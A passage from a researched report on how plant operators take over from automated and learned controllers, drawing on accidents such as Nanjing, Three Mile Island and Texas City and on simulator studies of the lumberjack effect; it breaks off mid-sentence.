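Automatic fallbacks spare the operator a sudden return to manual control, but they tend to act at a bad moment. A fallback that waits for a temperature to leave its range gives the conventional controller a plant that is already out of range, and one that waits until the software finds no safe option acts in unusual conditions. If the conventional controller cannot cope either, the operator takes over with less time and a plant that two different controllers have already adjusted. Engineers could test for this by starting the fallback from the states the optimizer puts the plant in, as well as from the states in which they tuned the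 fallback.

### Has anyone measured a takeover?

No published study appears to have measured how operators perform when they take over a plant from a learned controller. The companies report energy, quality and running time, but not how often operators stopped the controller, how long the plant took to settle, or whether the operators understood the plant's condition.

Experiments with learned software in control rooms have mostly tested systems that advise operators. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 participants dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with recommendations from a system that combined reinforcement learning with a model built from expert knowledge. The researchers reported that participants who received the advice had a lower workload and were more aware of the situation.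 But the participants were already responsible for responding to the plant, so they did not have to work out what an automatic controller had been doing before they stepped in.

*Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* (2022), Automation World's report on the 2022 trial at the Yokkaichi plant, which JSR then owned, quotes the companies as saying that there are "still many situations where veteran operators must step in". Later publicity has tended to leave this remark out. It seems to refer to chemical plants in general rather than to this column, but it suggests that the companies expected takeovers to remain part of the operator's job.

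### What operators did with model predictive control

Refineries and chemical plants have used model predictive control for decades, and operators have often switched it off. Boder describes finding that a large optimization scheme at a refinery had been off for some time. The scheme covered a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, and several distillation columns. Operators had gradually narrowed the permitted ranges of flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimizer had nothing left to adjust. He has seen this more often than any other problem with such controllers.

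Suppose the operators of the invented column clamp the optimizer, letting it vary the feed only between 88 and 92 and the reflux only between 44 and 46. Its best setting is then a feed of 92 and a reflux of 44, which raises the profit from 81 to 83.2, an eighth of the improvement available. In return, the column stays 14 tonnes short of flooding and keeps about 7 tonnes of spare reflux. Engineers generally see clamping as poor discipline, and Boder recommends training operators to resist it. But clamping also guarantees that if the optimizer fails, the operators will take over a plant they know how to run. If they are to stop clamping, they need another way to cope with the takeover.

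Operators sometimes switch a controller off for technical reasons. Its model may no longer fit because the plant runs at a different rate or a heat exchanger has fouled. Engineers may have left out a limit that matters to the operators. When one part of a large controller misbehaves, operators tend to turn off the whole controller instead of isolating the fault. Some operators missed the training because they were away when the engineers commissioned the controller, which Boder considers a legitimate reason to switch it off. Others prefer to run the unit themselves.

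Operators also turn off controllers that are working correctly. *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control*, a 2020 conference paper by Ranjan and Kaisare, summarises earlier work by Forbes and colleagues on why this happens. Operators went back to manual control when they did not understand the controller's moves or would have made different ones. Operators accustomed to single loops found large systems particularly hard to follow, and plants that reuse heat and material between units made this worse, because a change in one place affects many others.

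One reason for the difficulty is that the controller's response depends on which limits are active. While the invented column has room on both limits, a controller can correct poor quality by adding reflux, as an operator would. At the flooding limit, it also has to cut the feed. The same symptom now produces a different response, although nobody has changed the controller. *Best practices improve control system performance*, a 2006 special report in Oil & Gas Journal, warns that a controller's behaviour can change significantly as the set of active limits changes, and that operators will quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes against limits they do not understand. Pilots had similar trouble with the descent calculations hidden inside their flight computers.

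Guerlain and colleagues, whose work Ranjan and Kaisare also summarise, blamed part of the problem on designers who overlook how people will use the controller. They recommended displays that show its actions visually. With tables of numbers, operators have to work out in their heads how several linked variables will move over the next half hour. Such a display could show less for a learned controller that does not calculate future moves. Ranjan and Kaisare found few studies that measured these difficulties systematically, and they built a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator so that researchers could measure them.

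Figures on how often plants use predictive control are old. The Oil & Gas Journal article cites a Shell survey in which advanced controllers ran 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon that found 77%. These averages mean about 51 and 84 days a year without the controller. The article also states that such systems commonly deliver only half of their original value within three years. It recommends monitoring the controllers and introduces a second article about software for doing so, which may have encouraged a gloomy picture.

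Running time overstates how well operators and controllers work together, since a clamped controller still counts as on. But if the controller is off for several weeks a year, operators regularly run the plant without it, which puts them in a better position than pilots. A learned controller that runs for four years almost without interruption is more valuable but gives operators far less practice. The surveys did not count the takeovers or record how they went. Some of the time with the controller off also gives operators no useful experience of running at the optimum, because they can move back to their usual operating point and stay there.

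### Six hours at an air separation plant

One published account, *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023), describes a takeover from a predictive controller in detail. The plant supplies oxygen to a steelworks in Nanjing, China, by cooling air until it liquefies and distilling it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. When the steelworks needs more or less oxygen, ten valves and flow settings have to change together. An operator doing this by hand makes 80 to 100 adjustments in the 20 minutes allowed for a 5% change in load, so the plant had installed a predictive controller to make them.

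During one automatic load change, an instrument engineer recalibrated the sensor for the argon content of a key stream, which left it reading about 2.6% too low. The controller weighted this reading heavily and responded to the false value, and nitrogen began to block the argon columns. The operators did not recognise that the controller was behaving abnormally and left it on until the blockage indicator fell to 97% and an alarm sounded. They then switched to manual, but the indicator kept falling past 92%, the level at which the plant must stop production. The accident lasted six hours, wasted a large amount of argon and disrupted steel production. Once the plant was stable, the operators gave control back to the controller.

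Yang and colleagues attribute the worsening after the takeover to slow and inefficient manual control, which probably contributed but may not be the whole explanation. They note that the process responds slowly. In one of their simulator demonstrations, a predictive controller took over from a struggling trainee, and the argon reading kept rising for a while before it recovered. Some of the fall from 97% to 92% may therefore have resulted from conditions before the Nanjing operators took over. They inherited a developing blockage in a task that normally needs four or five adjustments a minute, with a sensor that was still giving misleading readings or had only just stopped.

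The researchers then built a training system in which the controller is sometimes made to err, and compared two novice operators, one who had learned load changes from the system and one who had learned them from the plant's chief operator. In three simulated load changes, the controller went wrong at a chosen moment, and the novices had to notice, take over and finish the load change. Even the fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the error, because the effects of a wrong decision take time to appear. The novice trained by the system took over earlier each time and scored higher. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the difference in scores to the condition of the plant, which was worse by the time the slower novice took over.

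The experiment had one person in each group, so it cannot show that the training caused the difference. The system-trained novice was also better at ordinary load changes by the end of training, averaging 91.7 points out of 100 against 85.3. Both novices could probably guess that something would go wrong, unlike the operators at Nanjing. The delay of nearly two minutes is more informative than the comparison, because it occurred in people who had reason to be suspicious.

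## Have plants had accidents of the same kind?

The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Milford Haven in 1994 and Texas City in 2005 did far more damage than the one at Nanjing. They resemble the aviation cases in some ways, but none began with automation handing over a healthy plant. In all three, operators misjudged for hours how much liquid was inside their equipment.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

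In the reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators. There the heat boiled a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the reactor's water under pressure.

On 28 March 1979 the feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air system that worked the valves on the feedwater-cleaning equipment, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened, as it should have. When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open.

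In the Three Mile Island accident, a control room light showed that the control system had sent the signal to close a valve, but not whether the valve had closed. The operators believed it had, but it was still open, and the reactor lost water through it for more than two hours, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*.

Emergency injection started automatically and added 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut it to less than 100 because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. They had learned to keep that level within limits and not to let the tank fill completely, since the pressure can jump without a cushion of steam. But water was escaping through the top of the pressurizer, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed more water up into it, so the pressurizer was filling while the reactor was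 losing water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection alone.

The control room made the misunderstanding hard to correct. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged alarms ran more than an hour behind. Lit alarms were also normal there, and a shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 lit.

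A crew at the Davis-Besse plant had already made the same mistake in September 1977. Their reactor, from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, also lost its feedwater, and its relief valve stuck open. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly as Three Mile Island did. His crew also interfered with the injection, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising. They stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing a second valve, and because the reactor was at only 9% power, there were no serious consequences. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, another at the Tennessee Valley Authority and an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all saw the danger more than a year before Three Mile Island, but nobody passed clear instructions to the plants.

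Safe outcomes had made a shared misunderstanding look unimportant before Three Mile Island, as they had before Air France 447. Other investigators blamed Three Mile Island on operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not think their error explained its fundamental causes. The Davis-Besse event supports the commission, because crews at both plants drew the same wrong conclusion from the same reading.

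### Milford Haven, 1994

A lightning storm disrupted several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on the morning of 24 July 1994. The operators kept part of the refinery running. About five hours later, a vessel that had been filling with liquid hydrocarbons overflowed into the flare system, which was not built to carry so much liquid. A pipe broke, and the escaping vapour exploded.

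At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, liquid flowed into a vessel but not out because the outlet valve was closed. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that the control system indicated the valve was open. The control screens also had no overview of the process that could have prompted the operators to compare the flows in and out. HSE criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and found that the company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

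By the end, alarms could no longer help the operators. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* reports that the two operators in the control room faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, with no order of priority. At one alarm every 2.4 seconds, an operator could not read them, let alone decide which mattered.

### Texas City, 2005

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped liquid in for about three hours while letting almost none out, until the tower overflowed.

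A single level transmitter measured the liquid at the bottom of the tower, and it covered only 5 feet, from about 4 to 9 feet above the base. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, compares the displayed level with the level investigators calculated afterwards.

| Time | Displayed level | Height that this implied | Actual height |
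|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 a.m. | 97% | 8.9 feet | About 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The transmitter worked by buoyancy, so once liquid completely covered its float, the reading depended on the liquid's density and no longer on its height. The furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, so the displayed level fell as the tower filled.

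The operator at the control board believed the reading and had reasons to. The level normally dropped as the tower warmed up. One high-level alarm had sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but during the last 19 startups operators had run the tower with the level above that alarm's set point for more than 50 hours in total. A second, independent alarm was broken and never sounded. The glass gauge that outside operators could have checked had been unreadable for years. Operators had reported the transmitter as faulty, but supervisors had postponed the repair until after the startup.

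The operator had figures that contradicted the level reading. Just after 10 a.m., the instruments showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The second figure was wrong, since probably nothing was leaving, but even the displayed difference of 15,900 barrels a day, or about 3,700 cubic feet an hour, would raise the level in a tower 12.5 feet wide by about 30 feet an hour. The transmitter already read 97%, so the level could not have fallen slowly for three hours. But the operator's screen showed the flow out of the unit and not the flow in, and the startup procedure did not include comparing the two.

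The level valve was in manual, and the operator knew it was closed. He thought a colleague had told him not to send liquid to storage, but the colleague thought he had given a different instruction. The procedure called for automatic control with a target of 50%. Because the reading never fell below 78%, a controller in automatic would have kept the valve open, and the tower would probably not have filled. Operators often used manual during startups because the level swung widely and too little liquid could damage the furnace. They did not know that too much liquid was also dangerous.

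The startup also included a takeover, though from another person. A night-shift operator had filled the tower past the top of the transmitter's range and left about an hour before his shift ended. His colleague at the control board had not done the filling and could pass on few details. The day operator had a one-line log entry: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." He did not know that the piping and heat exchangers were also already full. His supervisor arrived more than an hour late and did not speak to anyone from the night shift.

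At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose sharply. The crew blamed overheating at the bottom, which had happened in earlier startups, and vented some gas. That explanation fit their experience and let them keep their belief about the level. According to Landman's model, people usually deal with a surprise this way. The operator was also worried that no liquid was leaving, and a minute later he began to open the level valve.

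Opening the valve was the right way to empty the tower, but by then it made the immediate problem worse. The hot liquid that began to flow out at 12:59 passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The upper part of the tower heated rapidly and its contents swelled. At 1:14 liquid spilled over the top, and the relief valves opened. The crew still thought gas had caused the pressure, and the alarm that should have warned them of liquid in the relief system was also broken. They cut the furnace fuel, opened the level valve fully and started a pump, but nobody stopped the feed. The vapour cloud ignited six minutes after the relief valves opened.

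Following the procedure would probably have prevented the accident, as BP argued, but the CSB found that only one of the 19 startups had kept both the level and the pressure within their limits. Managers had computer records showing this but had not reviewed them effectively.

### How close is the likeness?

These accidents most closely resemble silent loss of control, as on Asiana 214. At Three Mile Island, the control system had commanded the relief valve to close, but nothing was holding the pressure. At Milford Haven, nothing was controlling the level in the vessel, although the indicated valve position suggested that liquid could leave. The Texas City operator was mistaken about the level itself, not the mode. He knew that no controller was holding the level, so a formal mode check would have found nothing wrong.

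The Asiana pilots did not take in a correct display, whereas the operators in these accidents read displays that were wrong or misleading. Training the operators to look more often would have helped little. They needed a second source of evidence, such as a switch that detects the valve's real position or a calculation of the liquid entering and leaving.

None of these accidents involved an automatic controller disconnecting and leaving operators with a sound plant. At Three Mile Island, the operators took over from a safety system that was responding correctly, and at Milford Haven they were already dealing with a badly disturbed refinery. At Texas City, the controller was off because the operator wanted it off. We can therefore learn little from these accidents about the first moments after automation disconnects, and more about how long a group can keep a wrong explanation. The Air France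 447 crew had less than four and a half minutes between the disconnection and the impact. The plant operators had hours, but the extra time did not help while each new reading seemed to have a familiar cause.

### What 325 French accidents show

The French Ministry of Ecology's study covers many more accidents, most of them far smaller. Its 325 cases, dating up to the end of 2012, come from ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents. All of them involved the processing function, the study's term for the part of an automated system between the sensors and the valves, which includes the computers, programs, screens and the people supervising from a control room.

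Too little automation was the problem in 50 of the cases. In the other 275, the processing function failed. The analysts attributed 173 of these (63%) to monitoring errors by control room operators and 102 (37%) to hardware or software. More than half of the accidents happened outside normal operation, for example during restarts or maintenance.

The French Ministry of Ecology sorts monitoring errors by the stage at which something went wrong.

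| Type of error | Meaning | Share of the 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The operator did not notice or did not receive the information | About half |
| Interpretation | The operator had the information but misjudged the state of the plant | More than a quarter |
| Decision | The operator understood the situation but chose the wrong action | Small |
| Execution | The operator chose the right action but carried it out badly or not at all | Smallest |

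The word "error" is misleading for many of these cases. Almost 80% of the perception errors, or roughly two in five of all the monitoring errors, happened because the necessary measurement was missing or out of service. Those operators could not have seen the problem on their screens however carefully they watched. The categories also overlap. Texas City could count as a perception error, because the true level was not displayed, or as an interpretation error caused by a false reading.

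False readings account for fewer than a tenth of the interpretation errors. Some may also appear among the component failures, but famous accidents still seem to give false readings too much prominence. Operators more often misjudged the plant because they did not know it well enough, had lost touch with the equipment behind the screens, or had too many alarms. The study cites measurements from North American control rooms in the oil, chemical and power industries, where alarms averaged 1,200 to 2,000 a day, when good practice is 150 to 300. In the busiest ten minutes, operators received 180 to 350.

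Training was also limited. The study cites a 2002 British survey of 107 automated sites, of which 23% had a specific programme to train control room operators in control procedures and emergencies, and 3% had a simulator. Those figures are old, and many plants have bought simulators since.

In the French cases, most decision errors came from operators who trusted automation too little, whereas aviation researchers worry mainly about people who trust it too much. At a power station in 2009, an operator overrode the high and very high level alarms to keep transferring fuel oil, and 22 cubic metres overflowed. At a chemical works in 2007, however, operators trusted automation too much. As at Texas City, they relied on one reassuring reading despite other evidence. A scale showed 132 tonnes in a tank with room for 150, and they ignored repeated pressure alarms. The scale had drifted, the tank's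 safety disc burst and 800 kilograms of a corrosive chemical escaped.

The proportions depend on which accidents were reported to the database and how well the summaries explain them. The ministry warns that reporting varies between industries and that the summaries do not always give accurate technical causes. The study also leaves out occasions when an operator noticed a problem and dealt with it, so it can show what tends to go wrong when operators fail, but not how often they fail.

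### Closer matches in smaller accidents

All three kinds of cockpit event appear among the minor French cases. In 2010 a faulty valve connection at a biogas plant disabled the automatic system that sent gas to storage or to a flare, while the plant went on producing gas. The control room operator could not move the valves remotely, so he had to go out and turn them by hand. One was stiff, and he needed breathing apparatus. About 600 kilograms of gas escaped in the 25 minutes before the situation returned to normal. This was a disconnection, but the operator seems to have known what to do. The delay came from reaching and moving the valves, a difficulty pilots rarely have.

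In 2005, automation at a chemical plant unexpectedly closed a control valve because one of two instruments measuring gas pressure at a furnace outlet was badly calibrated. Hydrogen chloride leaked for ten minutes. The pressure reading had no alarm, and an employee who lived next door reported the cloud. Nothing compared the two instruments. Similarly, nothing on Turkish Airlines 1951 stopped the autothrottle from acting on one faulty altimeter while the other worked. The plant later installed an alarm for differences between the two readings.

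A biofuel plant had a silent loss of control in 2006, when a fault in the automatic loading system filled a reactor and the equipment connected to it. A high level in a buffer tank started a pump, as designed, but the pump could not lower the level, and the liquid reached the flare and caught fire. Only one alarm went off, and the operators misinterpreted it because they lacked training. The running pump would have looked reassuring, much as a working cooling valve can hide how little capacity is left.

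The published summaries of these events are only a few sentences long. They show that plants have had the same kinds of events as aircraft, but give little idea of what the operators were thinking.

### Why optimizers are missing from the record

Detailed public accounts of a predictive controller or an optimizer leaving operators with a plant in difficulty are very rare. The Nanjing accident is the clearest case, and it began with a false sensor reading rather than an operating point that the operators could not manage. Predictive controllers do switch off unexpectedly or shed some of their loops, returning them to single-loop control, but plants rarely publish accounts of these events.

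Bad takeovers may go unrecorded partly because most of them probably end well. Operators can move the plant back to their usual operating point, or the shutdown system stops it, and the company loses some production. Accident databases mainly collect leaks, fires and explosions. Even when an optimizer does contribute to an accident, the record may not mention it. The French study separates hardware, software and human errors, but it does not record whether a conventional controller, a predictive controller or an optimizer was running the plant. The suppliers who publish the most about learned controllers also have little reason to describe bad takeovers.

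Accident records can miss most automation surprises. In the Dutch survey, only one of 180 damaged an aircraft. If an optimizer surprised a plant's operators ten times a year and the same proportion of surprises caused damage, the plant would have one damaging event about every 18 years, and investigators might blame the operator or a valve rather than the optimizer. The rate is invented and the proportion is rough, but the calculation shows that a short list of accidents is weak evidence that takeovers from optimizers go well.

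Companies could look for similar events in data they already have. Plant control systems usually record when a controller switches off, which set points the operators then change and how long the plant takes to settle. The CSB used such records to reconstruct 19 startups at Texas City. In 15 of them the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range, which engineers and supervisors at the refinery said they had not known.

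## Do plant operators fail at takeovers in experiments?

Accident records leave out most takeovers, but in a simulator researchers can choose what fails and who has to respond. They have tested students, engineers and licensed nuclear crews. Students often do worse after an automated aid fails if the aid had been doing more of the work. Professional operators have mostly not shown this decline, although few experiments have required them to take over from automation.

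### The lumberjack effect

Many human factors researchers expect that the more work an automated system does, the better people perform while it functions and the worse they perform when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The usual explanation for the worse performance is that people who no longer choose the actions themselves lose situation awareness, their grasp of what the system is doing and what it will do next.

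A system can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Its "degree of automation" (DOA) rises as it takes on later stages or does more within a stage. In a plant, an alarm system that filters out minor alarms gathers information, and software that recognises a fouled heat exchanger analyses it. An advisory optimizer chooses actions, and one that writes its own set points also carries them out.

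Onnasch led a meta-analysis of the effect in 2014, with Wickens among her co-authors. They found 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and counted two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then measured how well the ranking by automation matched the ranking by performance, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. If the conditions all differ in degree of automation, the formula is:

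τ = (C − D) / √(P × (P − T))

P is the number of pairs of conditions, C the pairs in which the more automated condition did better, D the pairs in which it did worse, and T the ties. An experiment that compares manual work with three versions of an aid has six pairs. If the more automated condition did better in five and tied in one, τ is 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. A value of −1 would mean that every increase in automation made performance worse.

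| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit of automation in routine operation is well supported. Only nine experiments tested for a decline after a failure, and five found one. The result for situation awareness is weaker than it looks because it comes from a one-tailed test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value. Rankings also discard the size of the effects, so an experiment in which automation delayed recovery by two seconds counts the same as one with a two-minute delay, provided both differences were significant.

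The researchers then looked separately at six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses actions. The trade-off seemed much stronger there, with an average τ of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. They concluded that people should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control matters.

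An advisory optimizer already crosses this boundary, because it chooses the set points even if an operator types them in. However, the −0.90 figure is a weak basis for design, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a complete breakdown, and both used the same simulator.

### What students did in AutoCAMS

That simulator is AutoCAMS, which Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin have used for much of their research. It imitates a spacecraft's life-support system, in which automatic controllers keep variables such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When a component fails, the participant has to find the fault, order the right repair and keep the affected variable within its limits by hand until the repair is done. AutoCAMS is therefore a small process-control task, although it doesn't simulate an industrial plant.

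In a 2012 paper, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared students who managed faults without help with students who used one of three versions of an aid. The first version only diagnosed the fault, the second also recommended what to do, and the third also carried out the recommended steps. The aid improved fault management while it worked (τ = 0.91). When it broke down and the students had to manage faults alone, those who had used the most automated version did worst.

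In a related experiment that the same three researchers published in 2011, τ was −1 after the breakdown, but situation awareness did not differ significantly. Either the experiment's measures failed to detect a loss of awareness, or people can get worse at a task for other reasons, such as lack of recent practice.

These experiments tested a takeover, because the students resumed work that the aid had been doing. But the students knew immediately that the aid was gone, had trained for the kind of faults they then faced, and did not inherit an operating point that the aid had chosen. They were also new to the system. Experienced plant operators have more skill to fall back on, but they may have gone years without using it.

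### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In an earlier exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning had pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone other than students. Two of those four measured performance after a failure, one with military personnel and one with air traffic controllers, and neither found a decline. A third tested airline pilots. The meta-analysis cites it as support for the trade-off, but it contributed no figure for a return to manual control. There was therefore little evidence from professionals either for or against the trade-off.

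Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three versions of a computerized procedure system, each more automated than the last. During the work a valve failed to close, the same type of fault that began the loss of water at Three Mile Island.

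More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault or reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack model predicts that it falls. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The automation never failed. The valve belonged to the plant, and the procedure system went on working. Software that helps crews manage faults could reasonably be expected to help more when it does more.
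- The awareness measure asked operators how important various plant parameters were in a given situation. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings of how far they were "out of the loop" followed the lumberjack prediction, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- There were only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference.
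- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with work after a failure.

The objection about what failed is the most important for plant operators. The crews never took back control from automation, so this was not a takeover. The experiment tested whether automated support helps a crew deal with a faulty plant, and found no sign that it does harm. A plant manager choosing a procedure system could use that result, but it is almost no evidence about what happens when an optimizer switches off.

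The number of crews also matters because the main result on fault handling is that the test found no difference. With eight crews each working under two conditions, a standard paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Psychologists would call that a very large effect, and the test could easily miss a smaller one that is still dangerous.

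Jamieson and Skraaning had answered some of this criticism in advance, in slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, that appear to describe the same experiment. They argued that the awareness measure had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment in the same laboratory, and that studies with similar methods had detected the expected effects. This makes it less likely that the method was too insensitive to detect an effect. But the rise in awareness had a p-value of 0.05, at the conventional threshold, so it is weak evidence that automation improves awareness.

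Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody knows how far the lumberjack effect applies to professionals in complex settings. That is the right conclusion to draw from the 2020 experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning showed that designers had been relying on a prediction with very little evidence from control rooms, but they did not show that the prediction is wrong.

Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied expert railway signallers in a realistic simulation with three levels of automation. They reported that their results confirmed some of the findings from simpler laboratory tasks. Signallers, like plant operators, supervise an automatic system that usually works without their help.

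### A reactor that started itself

Another nuclear study in the 2018 slides comes closer to a takeover. In 2009, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway gave operators a simulated plant whose automation took it from a cold start to 50% of full power and monitored it for ordinary deviations. The operators had to support the automation when something failed. They had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant.

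The researchers expected the crews to lose touch with the plant. To find cases, they looked for unusually poor performance and awareness scores, then checked video, simulator logs and interviews. A process expert also watched each crew and pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to have fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases and 127 in which the crews seemed to have kept up. After specialists examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline had not occurred.

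This is some of the best evidence that trained operators can supervise a highly automated plant without losing track of it. However, the slides describe no comparison with a less automated plant for this question, so the conclusion depends on experts' judgement of what counts as being out of the loop. The operators were also new to the automation, so the study cannot show how years of relying on it would affect their skills.

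An experiment at a French simulator in 2002 compared degrees of automation, again with computerized procedures. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on failure handling, awareness or workload. If each participant tried all three versions, the reported statistics suggest that only about six people took part. According to one slide, they were mostly engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, but another slide lists them as licensed operators. A null result from so few people is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

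Jamieson and Skraaning also tried to measure how automated real work is. They took six realistic scenarios that a team of experts had classified as high or low in automation, and calculated scores for them from the simulator's logs. They counted how often and for how long the controllers, protection systems and automatic programs had acted, and subtracted what the operators had done by hand. The results varied so much with the formula that almost any classification was possible. They began to suspect that the degree of automation can't be separated from the task.

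That is too pessimistic for a narrow question, such as whether an optimizer should recommend set points or write them, but it is a fair warning against ranking whole plants. An operator may have the feed rate on full automatic control and a level valve in manual, as on the morning of the Texas City explosion, and a single score for that control room would hide this important difference.

### Are laboratory failures too simple?

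The dispute about the relief valve depends on what counts as a failure of automation. Wickens and colleagues count a failure only when the support system itself breaks down or makes an error. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that this definition is too narrow, but that counting any misconception a person has about automation would be too broad. They reviewed three aviation events that the narrow definition did not fit. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the software did what its designers intended but acted on false readings.

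*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) fully describes the categories used to sort the failures. The last column gives examples of accidents that fit them.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation loses power, has broken hardware or contains an error in its program or logic | The biogas plant whose automatic valve system stopped working |
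| Systemic failure | The automation acts on bad data, hides a fault elsewhere, conflicts with another automatic system or runs outside the conditions it was designed for | Turkish Airlines 1951, and the argon sensor at Nanjing |
| Breakdown in interaction | The automation enters a hidden mode, misleads its users or blocks an action they need to take | The autothrottle on Asiana 214 |
| Human or organizational slip | Users have a wrong idea of the automation, too little training or too much work | Asiana 214 again, since the pilot misunderstood HOLD |

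Asiana 214 fits two rows, so the categories overlap. Some also mix causes with effects, since a hidden mode may cause a pilot to misunderstand the automation. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, welcomes the category of systemic failure but objects to a separate category for human slips. She argues that people often misunderstand automation because of how a company designed it or taught it, so researchers should study how the whole system of people and machines responds.

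These faults do not weaken the main argument, which is that experimenters have mostly studied the kind of failure that is easiest to stage. The aid in AutoCAMS stopped working, which is an elementary failure. Researchers in other fields have made similar choices. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed studies of driving automation and found only two that used a systemic failure.

In a systemic failure, people must first notice that they have to take over, which the Nanjing operators did late. Experiments with sudden breakdowns leave out this stage, so they probably underestimate how badly a takeover can go. But they may also exaggerate the difficulty, because plant operators learn when their automation tends to struggle, for example during a restart or a change of feed, and can prepare for it. Participants can't learn this when breakdowns happen at random.

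People may also respond differently when they think the failing system is intelligent. Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three operated a simulated reconnaissance aircraft. In some teams, one member was a researcher playing an autonomous system that sometimes misunderstood its instructions. When a display failed, the human members worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the supposedly autonomous teammate failed, they kept repeating their request, and often gave up and moved on to the next target. Some thought they must be at fault, because an artificial intelligence should know the task better than a beginner.

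The ENEOS operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI may have had a similar doubt, although they were experienced. Operators who trust the machine over their own judgment could delay a takeover even after noticing something odd. The aircraft experiment tested novices in a different task, so this remains a hypothesis about plants.

Halden researchers have begun to test systemic failures. Skraaning's slides describe experiments with a simulator of a small modular reactor, in which operators working alone face automation that works toward its own goals without detecting a fault in the plant, or automatic systems that work against each other. The researchers aim to measure how this affects operators and find ways to help them. The slides give no results, but the scenarios resemble Nanjing and China Airlines 006 much more closely than an AutoCAMS breakdown does.

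### Advice from an AI, takeover from a controller

The largest recent group of control-room experiments comes from researchers in Turin and Dublin, who built a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the full design. Ninety-two people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with some staff, were split into four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and unprioritised alarms. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth also had an AI that suggested what to do.

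Each participant faced three scenarios:

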